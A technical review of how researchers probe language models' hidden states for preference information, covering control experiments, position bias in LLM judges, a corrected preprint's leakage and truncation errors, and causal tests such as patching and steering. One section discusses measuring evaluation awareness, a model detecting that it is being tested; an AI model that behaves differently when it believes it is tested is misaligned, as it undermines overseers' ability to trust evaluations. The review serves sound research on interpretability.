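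The result also depends on whether the untrained model keeps trained word vectors. Hewitt and Liang put a random LSTM on top of ELMo's trained word vectors, and a linear probe on it still reached 96.3%, while a probe on the fully reset GPT-2 reached only 38.8%. The two experiments also differ in data and training, but a study should at least report whether it reset the word vectors.

Comparing accuracy alone can also make this control understate what ELMo's contextual training contributed. ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the random LSTM on trained word vectors, but its selectivity is 31.4 points, compared with 20.6 for the LSTM. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on ELMo rely less on word identity and more on something the network has learned.

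### Text-only classifiers

A simple classifier trained on the text itself can show how much of a result requires a language model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined a standard set of 400 prompts, labeled as tests or real use, for measuring evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.595, and shuffled labels gave 0.515.

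The test prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so words such as "choice" give away the label. A direction in the hidden states that tracks question format would also separate the two sets, even if it represented nothing about being tested. Noël doesn't claim that the word counter is better than the published probes, because only the word counter was trained on these labels.

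Preference studies can make the comparison fairer by training both classifiers on the same pairs. If word counts predict preference as well as the hidden states do, the accuracy is not evidence that the model has computed anything relevant. If the hidden states do better, they make available information that word counts miss, though that information could still be about style. The text classifier has to stay simple, because a large trained network could learn preference itself and outperform a classifier on the frozen model's hidden states.

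### Randomized directions

Some probes don't train on the labels used to score them. In the evaluation-awareness studies, researchers average the hidden states for one set of prompts and subtract the average for a contrasting set to get a direction. They score it by the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer. Chance performance is therefore above zero, because a direction that ranks the groups backwards counts as much as one that ranks them correctly, and taking the best layer raises the score further.

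Noël estimated it by randomizing the directions. One published direction came from 204 questions, each with two contrasting answers. Averaging the 204 differences between their hidden states gives

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the states for the two answers to question i. Multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging removes the direction's meaning but keeps the data, the model and the scoring method.

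Across four models and two prompt formats, random directions reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score of 0.190 was below the average for random directions in both formats (0.220 and 0.203). Three of the four models beat their random directions by a clear margin in one format, but none did so in both. Many directions can separate the two groups of prompts because the groups look so different.

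A second control used random vectors that changed from layer to layer about as smoothly as the real ones. On Noël's own directions, six of seven models fell below this control, compared with three for randomized signs. Noël prefers the randomized signs, which change only the labels that give the direction its meaning.

Preference probes trained and tested on separate labeled pairs need this control less, because a meaningless direction scores about 50% when its sign is fixed in advance. The control matters more for unsupervised probes on contrast pairs, where someone has to choose the sign afterwards. Randomizing the signs of the differences wouldn't work for these probes, since it leaves the first principal component unchanged. It would be better to compare them with random directions that get the same choice of layer and sign.

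A direction that beats its random versions can still depend heavily on wording. Noël built 36 directions for each model by changing the wording that marked the prompts as a test or as ordinary use, keeping the rest of the text identical. Among four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. Preference probes that read a judge's hidden states also depend on a prompt, so a comparison of judges should repeat the measurement with several wordings.

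### Length and style

A reader that beats the longer-reply rule, as Kirin's probe does, may still rely heavily on length. Suppose the longer reply wins 53% of pairs, and a reader is right on 80% of those pairs but only 40% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 61.2%, compared with 53% for always choosing the longer reply, yet it picks the longer reply in about 71% of pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for the two groups would reveal this bias toward longer replies.

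A length-balanced subset contains equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter reply won. The same reader would score 60% on it, and that score doesn't depend on longer replies being more popular overall. But the 60% is an average of 80% on pairs the longer reply won and 40% on pairs the shorter reply won, so the balanced score alone would not show that the reader favors longer replies. Balancing also leaves other cues in place, such as formatting or tone, and reduces the number of test pairs.

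Residualization removes surface features from the hidden states instead of controlling for them through the choice of pairs. A regression predicts each hidden-state coordinate from the surface features, and the probe or evaluator head receives only the part that the regression can't predict. In the example below, each number is the value for reply A minus the value for reply B, with length in hundreds of words.

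| Pair | Length difference | Hidden-state difference | Predicted from length | Residual | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | B |
| 3 | −1 | −4 | −2 | −2 | B |
| 4 | −2 | −3 | −4 | 1 | A |

The best-fitting slope is the sum of the products of the second and third columns divided by the sum of the squared length differences, which is 20/10, or 2. Picking the longer reply is right for two of the four pairs. The original coordinate is also right for two, with one tie and one error. The residual is right for all four, so the coordinate contained a preference signal that length had obscured. With real data, researchers should fit the regression on the training pairs only and apply it unchanged to the test pairs.

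The method can remove real information about quality that correlates with length, and it can also leave some of the length signal behind. Suppose a coordinate's difference is 1 whenever A is longer and −1 whenever B is longer, so it contains only length information. For the same four pairs, the slope is 0.6 and the residuals are −0.2, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2. All four residuals are different, so a nonlinear head could recover the length difference exactly. Removing a straight-line effect of length is therefore a better control for linear probes than for nonlinear heads. Mukherjee and Sitaram used linear probes, which stayed above chance after this treatment.

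### Matched heads and new domains

Making two heads the same size rules out size as the reason they differ in accuracy. Kirin did this by shrinking the pair network to the size of the per-reply network. But heads with the same number of parameters can still differ in capacity. Hewitt and Liang's 10-unit nonlinear probe and their linear probe with a 10-value bottleneck have almost the same number of weights, yet they score 80.6% and 64.0% on a control task with random tags. Matching heads by their accuracy on a control task would be more reliable than matching them by size.

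Testing a trained probe or evaluator head on a different dataset shows whether what it learned is specific to the original texts and annotators. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) uses linear probes to predict whether a judge will change its verdict when the two answers swap places. The probes beat a combination of simpler predictors on JudgeBench and worked on MT-Bench without further training.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) applies the same test to preference. It compares several ways of training a reward model on labels from a weaker model. For each model, it freezes the hidden states and trains the same kind of linear probe on preference labels from HelpSteer3. The probe was 4.1 points more accurate on HelpSteer3 when the reward model was trained with ANCHOR than with the basic method. The lead was 4.9 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and 0.9 points on UltraFeedback, neither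 of which the probe had trained on. Because the type of probe and its training labels stayed the same, this is good evidence that the states differ in how much preference information a linear probe can use. But the probe doesn't separate verbosity from other qualities. If raters in all three datasets liked longer replies, a probe that learned to favor length would transfer too.

Running a control on the new domain too makes the result easier to interpret. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each Llama probe to the other 24 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.663, while probes trained on the within-position labels reached only 0.518. The transfer therefore did not come mostly from a tendency for certain positions to succeed.

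### What each control supports

The most useful additions for testing whether a nonlinear head reads more preference information than a linear probe would be an untrained copy of the model and a control task with recurring units, with both the head and the probe tested on each. The other controls are more useful for determining what kind of information the head and the probe found.

| Control | Claim that a good result supports | What it can miss |
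|---|---|---|
| Random labels attached to a recurring unit | Memorizing that unit doesn't explain the reader's accuracy | A head that computes the distinction itself |
| Shuffled labels | No label information passed from training pairs to test pairs through duplicates or test-set tuning | Shared texts, answers hidden in the input, differences in capacity |
| Untrained network | Training the underlying model made preference easier to predict | Whether the model learned about quality, topic or style |
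| Simple text-only classifier | The hidden states offer more than word counts do | Subtler cues in the text |
| Randomized directions | The chosen direction predicts better than a meaningless one | Dependence on prompt wording, and surface cues that track the label |
| Length and style baselines | These features alone don't give the same accuracy | How much the reader relies on them |
| Length-balanced pairs | The reader works when neither longer nor shorter replies win more often | A lean toward longer or shorter replies, and other cues |
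| Residualized hidden states | Some signal remains after removing the straight-line effect of measured features | Curved effects and unmeasured features |
| Heads of equal size | A larger number of parameters doesn't explain the lead | Differences in capacity at the same size |
| New domain | The reader learned something that isn't specific to one dataset | Shortcuts that both datasets share |

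## How can a flawed pairwise test make a weak reader look strong?

The first version of Kirin's Ouro preprint appeared in April 2026 as *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* and reported 95.2% for its recurrent evaluator. The third version kept the evaluator's weights, changed only the test, and reported 64.7%.

### Three versions of one result

| Reader and task | First version | Second version (July) | Third version |
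|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent evaluator, ranking pairs | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on differences, ranking pairs | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on single replies, labeling each reply | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

In the first version, the linear probe that saw the difference between two replies did well. It scored 63 points higher than the linear probe that saw one reply at a time, which did much worse than chance. Kirin concluded that Ouro stores preference mainly as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each one.

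The 95.2% accuracy was suspicious because, by the earlier estimate, even a reader that always picked the majority answer would match only about three quarters of the labels. Kirin had computed the accuracy against these human labels, so their noise limited how high it could go. That limit applies even if, as the first version suggested, the evaluator was measuring how consistently Ouro organizes its own values, which could be less noisy than human judgment.

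Kirin found the first problems while auditing the work for a follow-up study. A correction in the July version retracted all three figures but kept the smaller claim that the probe on differences was 2.3 points more accurate than the probe on single replies. The third version reported another error and withdrew the remaining evidence, because linear probes cannot test whether preference is stored as a relation.

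### A lean toward the first reply

In the original test, the preferred reply always came first, and a positive score counted as correct. A reader that gives every pair the same positive score gets 100% on this test. One of Kirin's early evaluators did this, scoring one pair +13.16 in one order and +13.05 in the other. Kirin noticed, began swapping the two replies at random during training, and penalized large scores. (The July correction instead says that the preferred reply always came first during training.) The evaluator that scored 95.2% no longer ignored the replies, but it still favored the first one.

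Scoring each pair in both orders separates this lean from the reader's opinion of the replies. Let s(c, r) be the score with the preferred (chosen) reply first and s(r, c) the score with the rejected reply first. A positive score always favors the reply in first position. Then

content part = ½[s(c, r) − s(r, c)]

order part = ½[s(c, r) + s(r, c)].

The score is the order part plus the content part when the preferred reply comes first, and the order part minus the content part when it comes second. The content part is positive when the reader favors the preferred reply after the effect of position cancels. The order part averaged +1.26 for Kirin's evaluator, and the table uses that value for two imaginary pairs.

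| Content part | Order part | Score with preferred reply first | Score with preferred reply second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | +1.26 | +0.86, counts as correct | +1.66, counts as wrong |
| +0.4 | +1.26 | +1.66, counts as correct | +0.86, counts as wrong |

Based on content alone, the reader scores the wrong reply higher in the first pair and the right reply higher in the second. The fixed-order test counts both pairs as correct because the order part adds 1.26 to the score, which outweighs any mistake with a content part above −1.26.

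When Kirin repeated the test, the evaluator was right on 94.9% of pairs when the preferred reply came first and 19.2% when it came second. The 75.7-point difference means it picked whichever reply came first on at least 75.7% of pairs. The content part had the right sign on 64.7% of pairs.

A simple model fits these three figures. It assumes that the order part is always 1.26 and that the content part follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 1.01. The model reproduces the 94.9% and the 19.2%, and it predicts that the content part is positive on 64.9% of pairs, almost exactly what Kirin measured. Adding a constant to a mediocre reader's score is therefore enough to explain the original result.

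If this evaluator scores each pair once, in a random order, its expected accuracy is about 57%, the average of 94.9% and 19.2%. Reaching 64.7% requires scoring each pair in both orders and subtracting one score from the other.

### Why the correlation missed it

Kirin had checked the evaluator by swapping the replies in 100 test pairs. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94. That looked like good evidence that the evaluator responded to the replies, since its score should then reverse when their order does.

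The evaluator did respond to the replies, but a correlation ignores the average of each set of scores. If the order part is the same constant for every pair, one score is that constant plus the content part, and the other is that constant minus the content part. Their correlation is exactly −1 whether the constant is 0, 1.26 or 100. A correlation of −0.94 shows only that the order part varies much less from pair to pair than the content part.

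The first version also reported two results that showed the lean. The scores in the two orders added up to +2.51 on average, when they should have canceled, and only 25% of pairs changed sign after the swap. Kirin treated the offset as harmless because the test always used the same order, but a fixed order is what lets the offset inflate accuracy.

The offset also explains an odd pattern over the five training epochs. Each order part below is half the corresponding average sum in the first version.

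| Epoch | Accuracy with preferred reply first | Average order part | Pairs whose score changed sign after swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | +0.52 | 57% |
| 2 | 95.2% | +1.26 | 25% |
| 3 | 89.5% | +0.82 | 44% |
| 4 | 67.2% | −0.11 | 96% |
| 5 | 62.4% | −0.19 | 96% |

The evaluator's ability to judge replies barely changed, while its bias toward the first position grew and then disappeared. The accuracy column rises and falls with the order part, but accuracy measured over both orders stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% throughout. Kirin originally mistook the rise and fall for a peak followed by severe overfitting, and credited a quirk of the learning-rate schedule with preserving the best evaluator.

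The training accuracy was a more reliable warning. Kirin had computed it with the replies in random order, and it was 64% at epoch 2. Kirin decided that swapping the replies had made this figure misleadingly low and trusted the 95.2% instead.

Testing for position bias requires no retraining, only a second score for every pair with the replies reversed. Accuracy is then computed from the content part of the scores. A reader can also be designed to have no position bias. The order part is exactly zero for a linear probe on differences with no constant, and for any reader that scores each reply separately and subtracts. Kirin's evaluator also starts with a subtraction, and its first normalization step preserves the sign reversal when the replies are swapped, but the nonlinear layers after that do not. In an ablation on 200 pairs, replacing the learned pooling with a plain average hardly affected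 the bias, while removing the normalization made it worse.

### Two rows from one pair

The linear probe's 84.5% had a different cause. For each pair, Kirin subtracted the rejected reply's state from the preferred reply's to get Δ, then made one row of data from +Δ, labeled "first reply preferred", and another from −Δ, labeled "second reply preferred". Kirin then split the rows at random into training and test sets, so many pairs had one row in each.

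The probe scores a row as w·Δ, and

w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ).

If the probe has memorized that +Δ should score above zero, it automatically scores −Δ below zero, which is the right answer for the mirrored row, even if it has learned nothing about preference. Kirin had cited this antisymmetry as a safeguard, but here it leaks the answer from the training set into the test set.

The original probe would have scored high even with meaningless labels. Kirin fitted it to about 1,000 examples, few enough that the probe's 2,048 weights could fit any labels. Suppose a coin toss decides which reply in each pair counts as preferred, and 80% of the rows go into training. About 80% of the test rows then have their mirror image in the training set, and the probe gets all of those right. It also gets half of the others right by luck, so it scores about 90%.

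A shuffled-label control would expose this leak only if it shuffled whole pairs. Reversing the preference in a pair changes the labels of both its rows, so the label on +Δ still determines the label on −Δ, and the probe still scores far above 50%. If the control instead gives each row its own random label, one label no longer determines the other. Accuracy then falls to about 50%, and the test appears to have no leak.

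The same mistake had the opposite effect on the probe that read single replies. Kirin labeled each preferred reply 1 and each rejected reply 0, and again split the rows at random. For 74% of the test rows, the other reply in the pair was in the training set. The two texts share the whole conversation before the final reply, so they have very similar averaged hidden states but opposite labels.

Suppose the preferred reply's state is (5, 1) and the rejected reply's is (5, −1), where the first number identifies the conversation and the second reflects the reply. Only the preferred reply is in the training set. Training moves the weights toward (5, 1), the direction that raises that reply's score fastest. With weights of (5, 1), the preferred reply scores 26 and the rejected reply scores 24, so the probe labels both as preferred. It has learned to recognize the conversation, but the test reply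 from that conversation always has the opposite label.

This mechanism can push accuracy far below chance. After removing the leak, the July version found an accuracy of 54.2%. If the original probe was equally accurate on rows without a partner in training, it must have labeled only about 10% of the rows with a partner correctly to average 21.75% overall. Kirin had treated this below-chance result as the key evidence about how Ouro stores preference, and it seems to have attracted less suspicion than a surprisingly high score would have.

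To find either leak, a researcher can give every source pair an identifier and count the identifiers that appear on both sides of the split, which should be zero. Kirin now recommends splitting the source pairs before making any rows from them, and having the code stop with an error if a pair appears on both sides. Counting identifiers would not have caught the evaluator's position bias, because the evaluator's training and test data were properly separated. Scoring both orders would not have caught the leaks, because a linear probe on differences already reverses its score exactly when the order is swapped.

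### Conversations cut off before the replies differ

The third error made a reader look worse than it was. Models and readers usually have a maximum input length, and one way to enforce it is to discard everything after the limit. If the limit is 384 tokens and the final replies in an HH-RLHF pair begin at token 400, this removes the only part that differs.

After this kind of truncation, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs consisted of two identical inputs. Truncation caused 615 of these, and the other 34 were identical to begin with. Identical inputs have identical hidden states, so Δ and the probe's score are both zero. Any reader can choose correctly between them only by luck.

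How much the identical pairs lower accuracy depends on how the test treats ties. The first version counted only scores above zero as correct. If the July test did the same, it counted all 649 identical pairs as errors, and a perfect reader could have reached only 91.9%. The July probe's 56.5% accuracy corresponds to about 4,522 correct pairs, which is 61.5% of the 7,351 pairs that were not identical. The third version, which keeps the end of each conversation, also reached 61.5%, so ties could account for most of the five-point rise. The exact match is partly luck, because the July probe apparently read all four loops and the later one read only the last.

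Truncation also distorted the comparison between the linear probe and the trained evaluator head. The evaluator had a longer limit, 1,024 tokens, so fewer of its pairs would have lost their final replies. It led the probe by 7.4 points in July, but by only 3.2 in the third version, once the probe's input included the final replies.

A few lines of code can count the pairs whose inputs are identical after truncation. This count doesn't include replies that lost only part of their text, so it also helps to report how many replies the limit cut short. Cutting the beginning of the conversation instead of the end avoids both problems for all but the longest replies, but it may remove the original request.

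### Position bias in prompted judges

Models prompted to compare two replies have the same kind of bias, and researchers describe it with nearly the same equation. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 language models, with the replies in both orders. They model the log-odds that a judge prefers reply i to reply j as

s(i) − s(j) + ab,

where a is +1 if i comes first and −1 if it comes second, and b is the judge's lean toward the first position. The difference in scores corresponds to the content part and b to the order part, except that b is the same for every pair. The idea goes back to a 1977 extension of the Bradley–Terry model by Davidson and Beaver.

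This model can sometimes measure the bias without showing any pair twice. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A. The three score differences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to 3b. The method needs loops like this one, so if each reply in a dataset appears in only one pair, the only option is to show pairs in both orders.

The size and direction of the bias vary widely. On a set of rated summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) finds almost no position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate lean toward the second reply for GPT-4o-mini, and a strong lean toward the second reply for Claude-Haiku-4.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, GPT-4o-mini favored the first reply on 21 of 29 questions. The bias evidently depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model, so a correction measured in one setting may not work in another.

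*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdict failed to reverse when the two answers were swapped. This happened 25.3% of the time for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Kirin's evaluator failed to reverse about 76% of the time, roughly matching the worst of these judges. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position matters most when the two replies are close in quality. A constant order part would have that effect, because it decides the verdict only when the content part is smaller.

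If the better reply is equally likely to come first or second, position bias pulls a judge's accuracy toward 50%, so the judge looks weak. If the better reply always comes first, a bias toward the first position raises accuracy instead. The risk is greater for a trained reader than for a prompted judge, because a fixed order in the training pairs also teaches it to favor that position.

### Leakage in other research

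Leakage between training and test data is common wherever scientists use machine learning. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) surveyed earlier reviews and found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where complex models seemed far more accurate than logistic regression. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better. The pattern is similar for Kirin's evaluator, though it kept a small lead over a linear probe after its own test was corrected. Kapoor and Narayanan add in their 2022 preprint that nobody could have found the civil-war errors just by reading the papers. They propose that researchers fill in a standard form explaining why each type of leakage is absent.

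The same difficulty arises with *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026), which uses the same kind of data as Kirin's first linear probe. Sinha, Garg and colleagues compared six methods of training on preferences, using three models with three to four billion parameters. They trained linear probes on +Δ and −Δ rows from 10,000 pairs, before and after each kind of training. The probes' accuracy at the best layer ranged from 76.6% to 97.0% and was highest after KTO, which learns from separate good and bad examples. DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from pairs, lowered it for two of the three models.

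Sinha and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. They don't say whether a pair's two rows always went into the same part. If they did, there is no leak of this kind. If the rows were divided at random, about 80% of the test rows would have had their mirror image in the training set. The description fits either case, so it isn't evidence of a leak.

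A leak alone could not explain the highest accuracies. These models' hidden states have between 2,048 and 3,072 coordinates, far fewer than the number of pairs. By the formula used earlier for random labels, an unpenalized linear probe would memorize only about 70% to 75% of the pairs. The labels in UltraFeedback also come from AI ratings, which may be easier to predict than crowdworkers' choices.

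When comparing training methods, Sinha and colleagues took each probe's pairs from the version of UltraFeedback that matched the method. The KTO version consists of individually labeled replies, so some of KTO's advantage might come from different test data. Probing every model on the same pairs would settle this.

A linear probe with no constant term doesn't need the mirrored rows. The loss on +Δ with the label "first" is −log σ(w·Δ). The loss on −Δ with the label "second" is −log[1 − σ(−w·Δ)], which is the same because 1 − σ(−x) = σ(x). The mirrored row therefore only counts the same pair twice. Training on one row per pair gives the same weights, and no pair can have one row in the training set and its mirror in the test set.

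## Does the model use the preference information that a probe finds?

A reader can pass every control described so far and still rely on information that has no effect on the model's output. A toy judge shows how decodability, causal influence and use can come apart. Its hidden state has two numbers, x and y. On ordinary pairs, both lie between −2 and 2, and both are positive when people prefer the first reply and negative when they prefer the second. The judge picks the first reply when

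x + max(0, y − 10) > 0.

A probe that reads only y predicts the human label perfectly, so the label is decodable from y. On a pair where x is −2, raising y to 15 gives −2 + 5 = 3 and flips the verdict, so y can also affect the verdict. But the second term is zero on every ordinary pair, so the judge's verdicts on those pairs depend only on x, and setting y to zero would change none of them.

### Removing a property and measuring the damage

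*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether BERT uses grammatical properties to predict words by removing information about those properties from its hidden states. The method trains a linear probe for a property and projects out the directions it reads. Projecting out a direction u of length 1 replaces the hidden state h with h − (h·u)u, which leaves nothing along u. The method then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the process until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output step receives the edited states, and any loss of accuracy in predicting words suggests that the property mattered.

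Removing many directions can damage unrelated information, so Elazar and colleagues removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94% accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
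| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information doesn't hurt word prediction. Parts of speech are about as easy to decode as named entities, yet removing them hurts prediction three times as much. Removing grammatical relations does only slightly more damage than removing the same number of random directions, so most of the loss comes from the number of directions removed. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt prediction, though six are too few to measure a correlation well.

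Whether a property matters also depends on the task. The table's results are for words that BERT could see. When BERT had to predict masked words, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4.

Ravichander and colleagues (2020) found that models encode linguistic properties their task doesn't require. A probe could likewise predict preference from features that the model computed for another purpose. Politeness, detail and tone, for example, help a language model predict the next word, and they also correlate with what people like.

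### Interventions on 41 judges

Mukherjee and Sitaram edited the hidden states of 41 language models while they were judging pairs of replies. They used three kinds of edit:

- Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another.
- Ablation removes a component of the model or a direction in its hidden states.
- Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction to a hidden state.

In the patching experiment, they ran each judge on the same two answers in both orders. They then copied the hidden state at the token just before the verdict from one run into the other, at one of ten depths, and let the model finish. The earliest depth at which this changed the verdict on more than half of the test pairs was, at the median, 58% of the way through the model, or about layer 23 of 40. Patches at lower layers probably fail because the hidden state at that token does not yet contain enough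 information about the answers, and later layers can still collect it from the original text.

The logit lens, which applies the judge's own output step to each layer, first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91, or about layer 36 of a 40-layer model. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the lens could read it. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest that the middle layers hold the decision in a form that later layers can use but the lens cannot read. A probe trained for each layer might find the decision at an earlier layer. The estimates are coarse because they use only ten depths and 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

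A patch copies the entire hidden state, including whatever it contains about quality, length and position. Patching can therefore locate information that determines the verdict without showing that a preference probe reads the same information. The depth at which patching first worked was also almost uncorrelated (0.06) with how much a probe improved on the judge's verdict, and Mukherjee and Sitaram treat the two as separate properties of a judge. The low correlation is only weak evidence about whether a judge uses the probe's information, because a judge that did use it could still reach its verdict at an early or late layer.

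Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the heads most responsible for position bias, that bias fell by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% when they removed random heads. They also found a direction that tracks answer length. Projecting it out changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias in the opposite direction, but agreement with human labels stayed the same.

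Removing the length direction did not make the verdicts more accurate, as it should have if length had merely been overriding a judgment of quality. This suggests that the preference information a probe can find had little influence on these verdicts. But the projection might also have removed useful information that correlates with length, which could have canceled out any gain in accuracy.

Steering along the bias directions flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases, so those directions influence the output. The experiments also show that inferring influence without an intervention is risky. Direct logit attribution estimates each component's contribution by passing its output straight to the model's output step. Its ranking of components had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing them. About 82% of the biased effect passed through later components, which this method leaves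 out.

Mukherjee and Sitaram leave open whether the judges used the preference information. When a probe is right and the verdict is wrong, that information evidently didn't decide the verdict, though it may have influenced it. A more direct test would be to remove the directions that predict human preference and check whether the judges' agreement with people falls more than when random directions are removed.

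### The choices of Gemma and Qwen

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied which tasks a language model chooses rather than what people like. They showed the model two tasks, such as a math problem and a request for a story, and let it choose which to complete. From many such choices, without human labels, they estimated a utility score for each task, much as the Bradley–Terry model estimates scores from people's choices.

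The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict each task's utility from the model's hidden state after the model had read that task alone. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic were still 0.83 and 0.87. These probes also beat probes trained on a separate text encoder's description of each task.

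In Gemma, the probe's direction strongly affected choices. At layer 23, the researchers added the direction to the hidden states of one task's tokens and subtracted it from the other's. As the amount added to a task went from −6% to +6% of the average hidden-state length, the probability that Gemma chose that task rose from about 1% to 99%. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and some test pairs contained tasks they had used to select the layer, so the exact figures are exploratory.

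The toy judge shows that a large push can have an effect even when ordinary differences between tasks have none. Gemma's hidden states have 5,376 coordinates, so a state's component along a random direction is typically about 1.4% of the state's length. A push of 6% is several times larger, though states may vary more along the preference direction than along a random one.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project, used a probe direction from layer 31. Steering with it shifted choices by only about 17% on pairs where Gemma had no strong preference, and the report described the causal evidence as weak. The later experiments found the strongest effect at layer 23 and almost none above layer 35.

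### Steering without necessity

Removing the direction from Gemma had almost no effect. The model made the same choice on 98% to 99% of pairs, even with the direction removed at layer 23, where steering had worked best. Removing a random direction changed more choices, leaving 75% to 96% the same.

Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma spreads the preference information over many directions, so it can choose without this one. New probes trained after the removal still predicted utilities well on familiar topics, though not on new ones, which supports this explanation. They also mention that one direction may be too small a part of the state to matter, but that doesn't fit the finding that removing random directions had a larger effect. That finding is surprising, since a random direction should contain very little of the state. The experiments show that the probe's direction can control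 Gemma's choices, but not that Gemma needs it to make them.

Patching shows that information can remain decodable after it stops influencing the model's choice. The researchers showed Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order and copied the hidden state at the end of the user's message from that run into the original run. At layers 28 to 34, this changed Gemma's choice more than half the time. At layer 35 it had almost no effect, even though probes could still predict preference from much later layers.

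In a further test, patching changed the choice about 84% of the time when both runs contained the same tasks. It still changed the choice 31% of the time when the researchers replaced both tasks in the second run with unrelated ones. Part of the signal evidently made the model pick the task in a particular position, whatever that task was. The patches in Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges could carry a similar signal, since they also came from runs with the answers in the opposite order.

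Steering failed in Qwen, changing choice probability by at most 6 percentage points at the standard strength, compared with 94 in Gemma. This was despite the probe predicting Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's. Gilg and colleagues point out that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which may make steering along a single direction less effective.

The Qwen experiment covered only ten pairs at six layers, however. In Gemma, steering worked best between about 27% and 42% of the way through the network. The layers tested in Qwen were 25% of the way through and 50% or more, so the experiment may have missed the layers where steering would work. The result is a clear reason not to infer influence from high accuracy, but it is weak evidence that the direction has no influence anywhere in Qwen.

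### When the model plays another character

A probe could predict utilities just by recognizing the type of task, for example by giving harmful requests a low score. Gilg and colleagues tested this by telling Gemma to play a cruel character who enjoys causing harm. Its choices changed enough that the new utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the original ones. But the original probe's scores had a correlation of +0.24 with the new utilities. This correlation is weak, but the probe must have responded to more than the type of task.

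The researchers also used the probe to score conversations in which the assistant had already completed a harmful or a harmless request. Harmful conversations normally scored 4.52 points lower than harmless ones, but under the cruel character they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on the separate text encoder still scored the harmful conversations lower under that character. In Qwen, the gap narrowed but did not reverse. The same was true in Gemma when the probe read the request instead of the reply.

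An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* describes the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", while the later version makes the weaker claim that some information transfers. When the researchers trained Qwen to behave sadistically instead of instructing it to, a probe from the original model had a correlation of −0.10 with the new model's utilities.

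### Probe accuracy and the quality of trained models

A reward model's hidden states might also indicate how useful the model will be for training other models. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built the MRMBench benchmark to test this. They freeze each reward model and train linear classifiers on its last hidden state to predict labels for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They report that the classifiers' accuracy correlates strongly with the quality of language models trained with those reward models by reinforcement learning.

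This correlation could make the benchmark an easy way to choose a reward model, but it doesn't show that the reward depends on the information the classifiers find. Better training data could improve both the hidden states and the rewards. The reward is h·w, a weighted sum of the values in the last hidden state h, so adding v to h changes the reward by exactly v·w. If the direction for verbosity is at right angles to w, moving h along that direction doesn't change the reward, even if a classifier can detect verbosity perfectly. Researchers could check this directly from the weights.

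Some of the classifier scores may not reflect the hidden states at all. Five reward models of different sizes have exactly the same accuracy on the easier complexity task, 90.9%, and two have exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Classifiers that always give the most common label would produce such ties, and their accuracy would measure only how common that label is. Reporting the accuracy of always choosing that label would show whether this happened.

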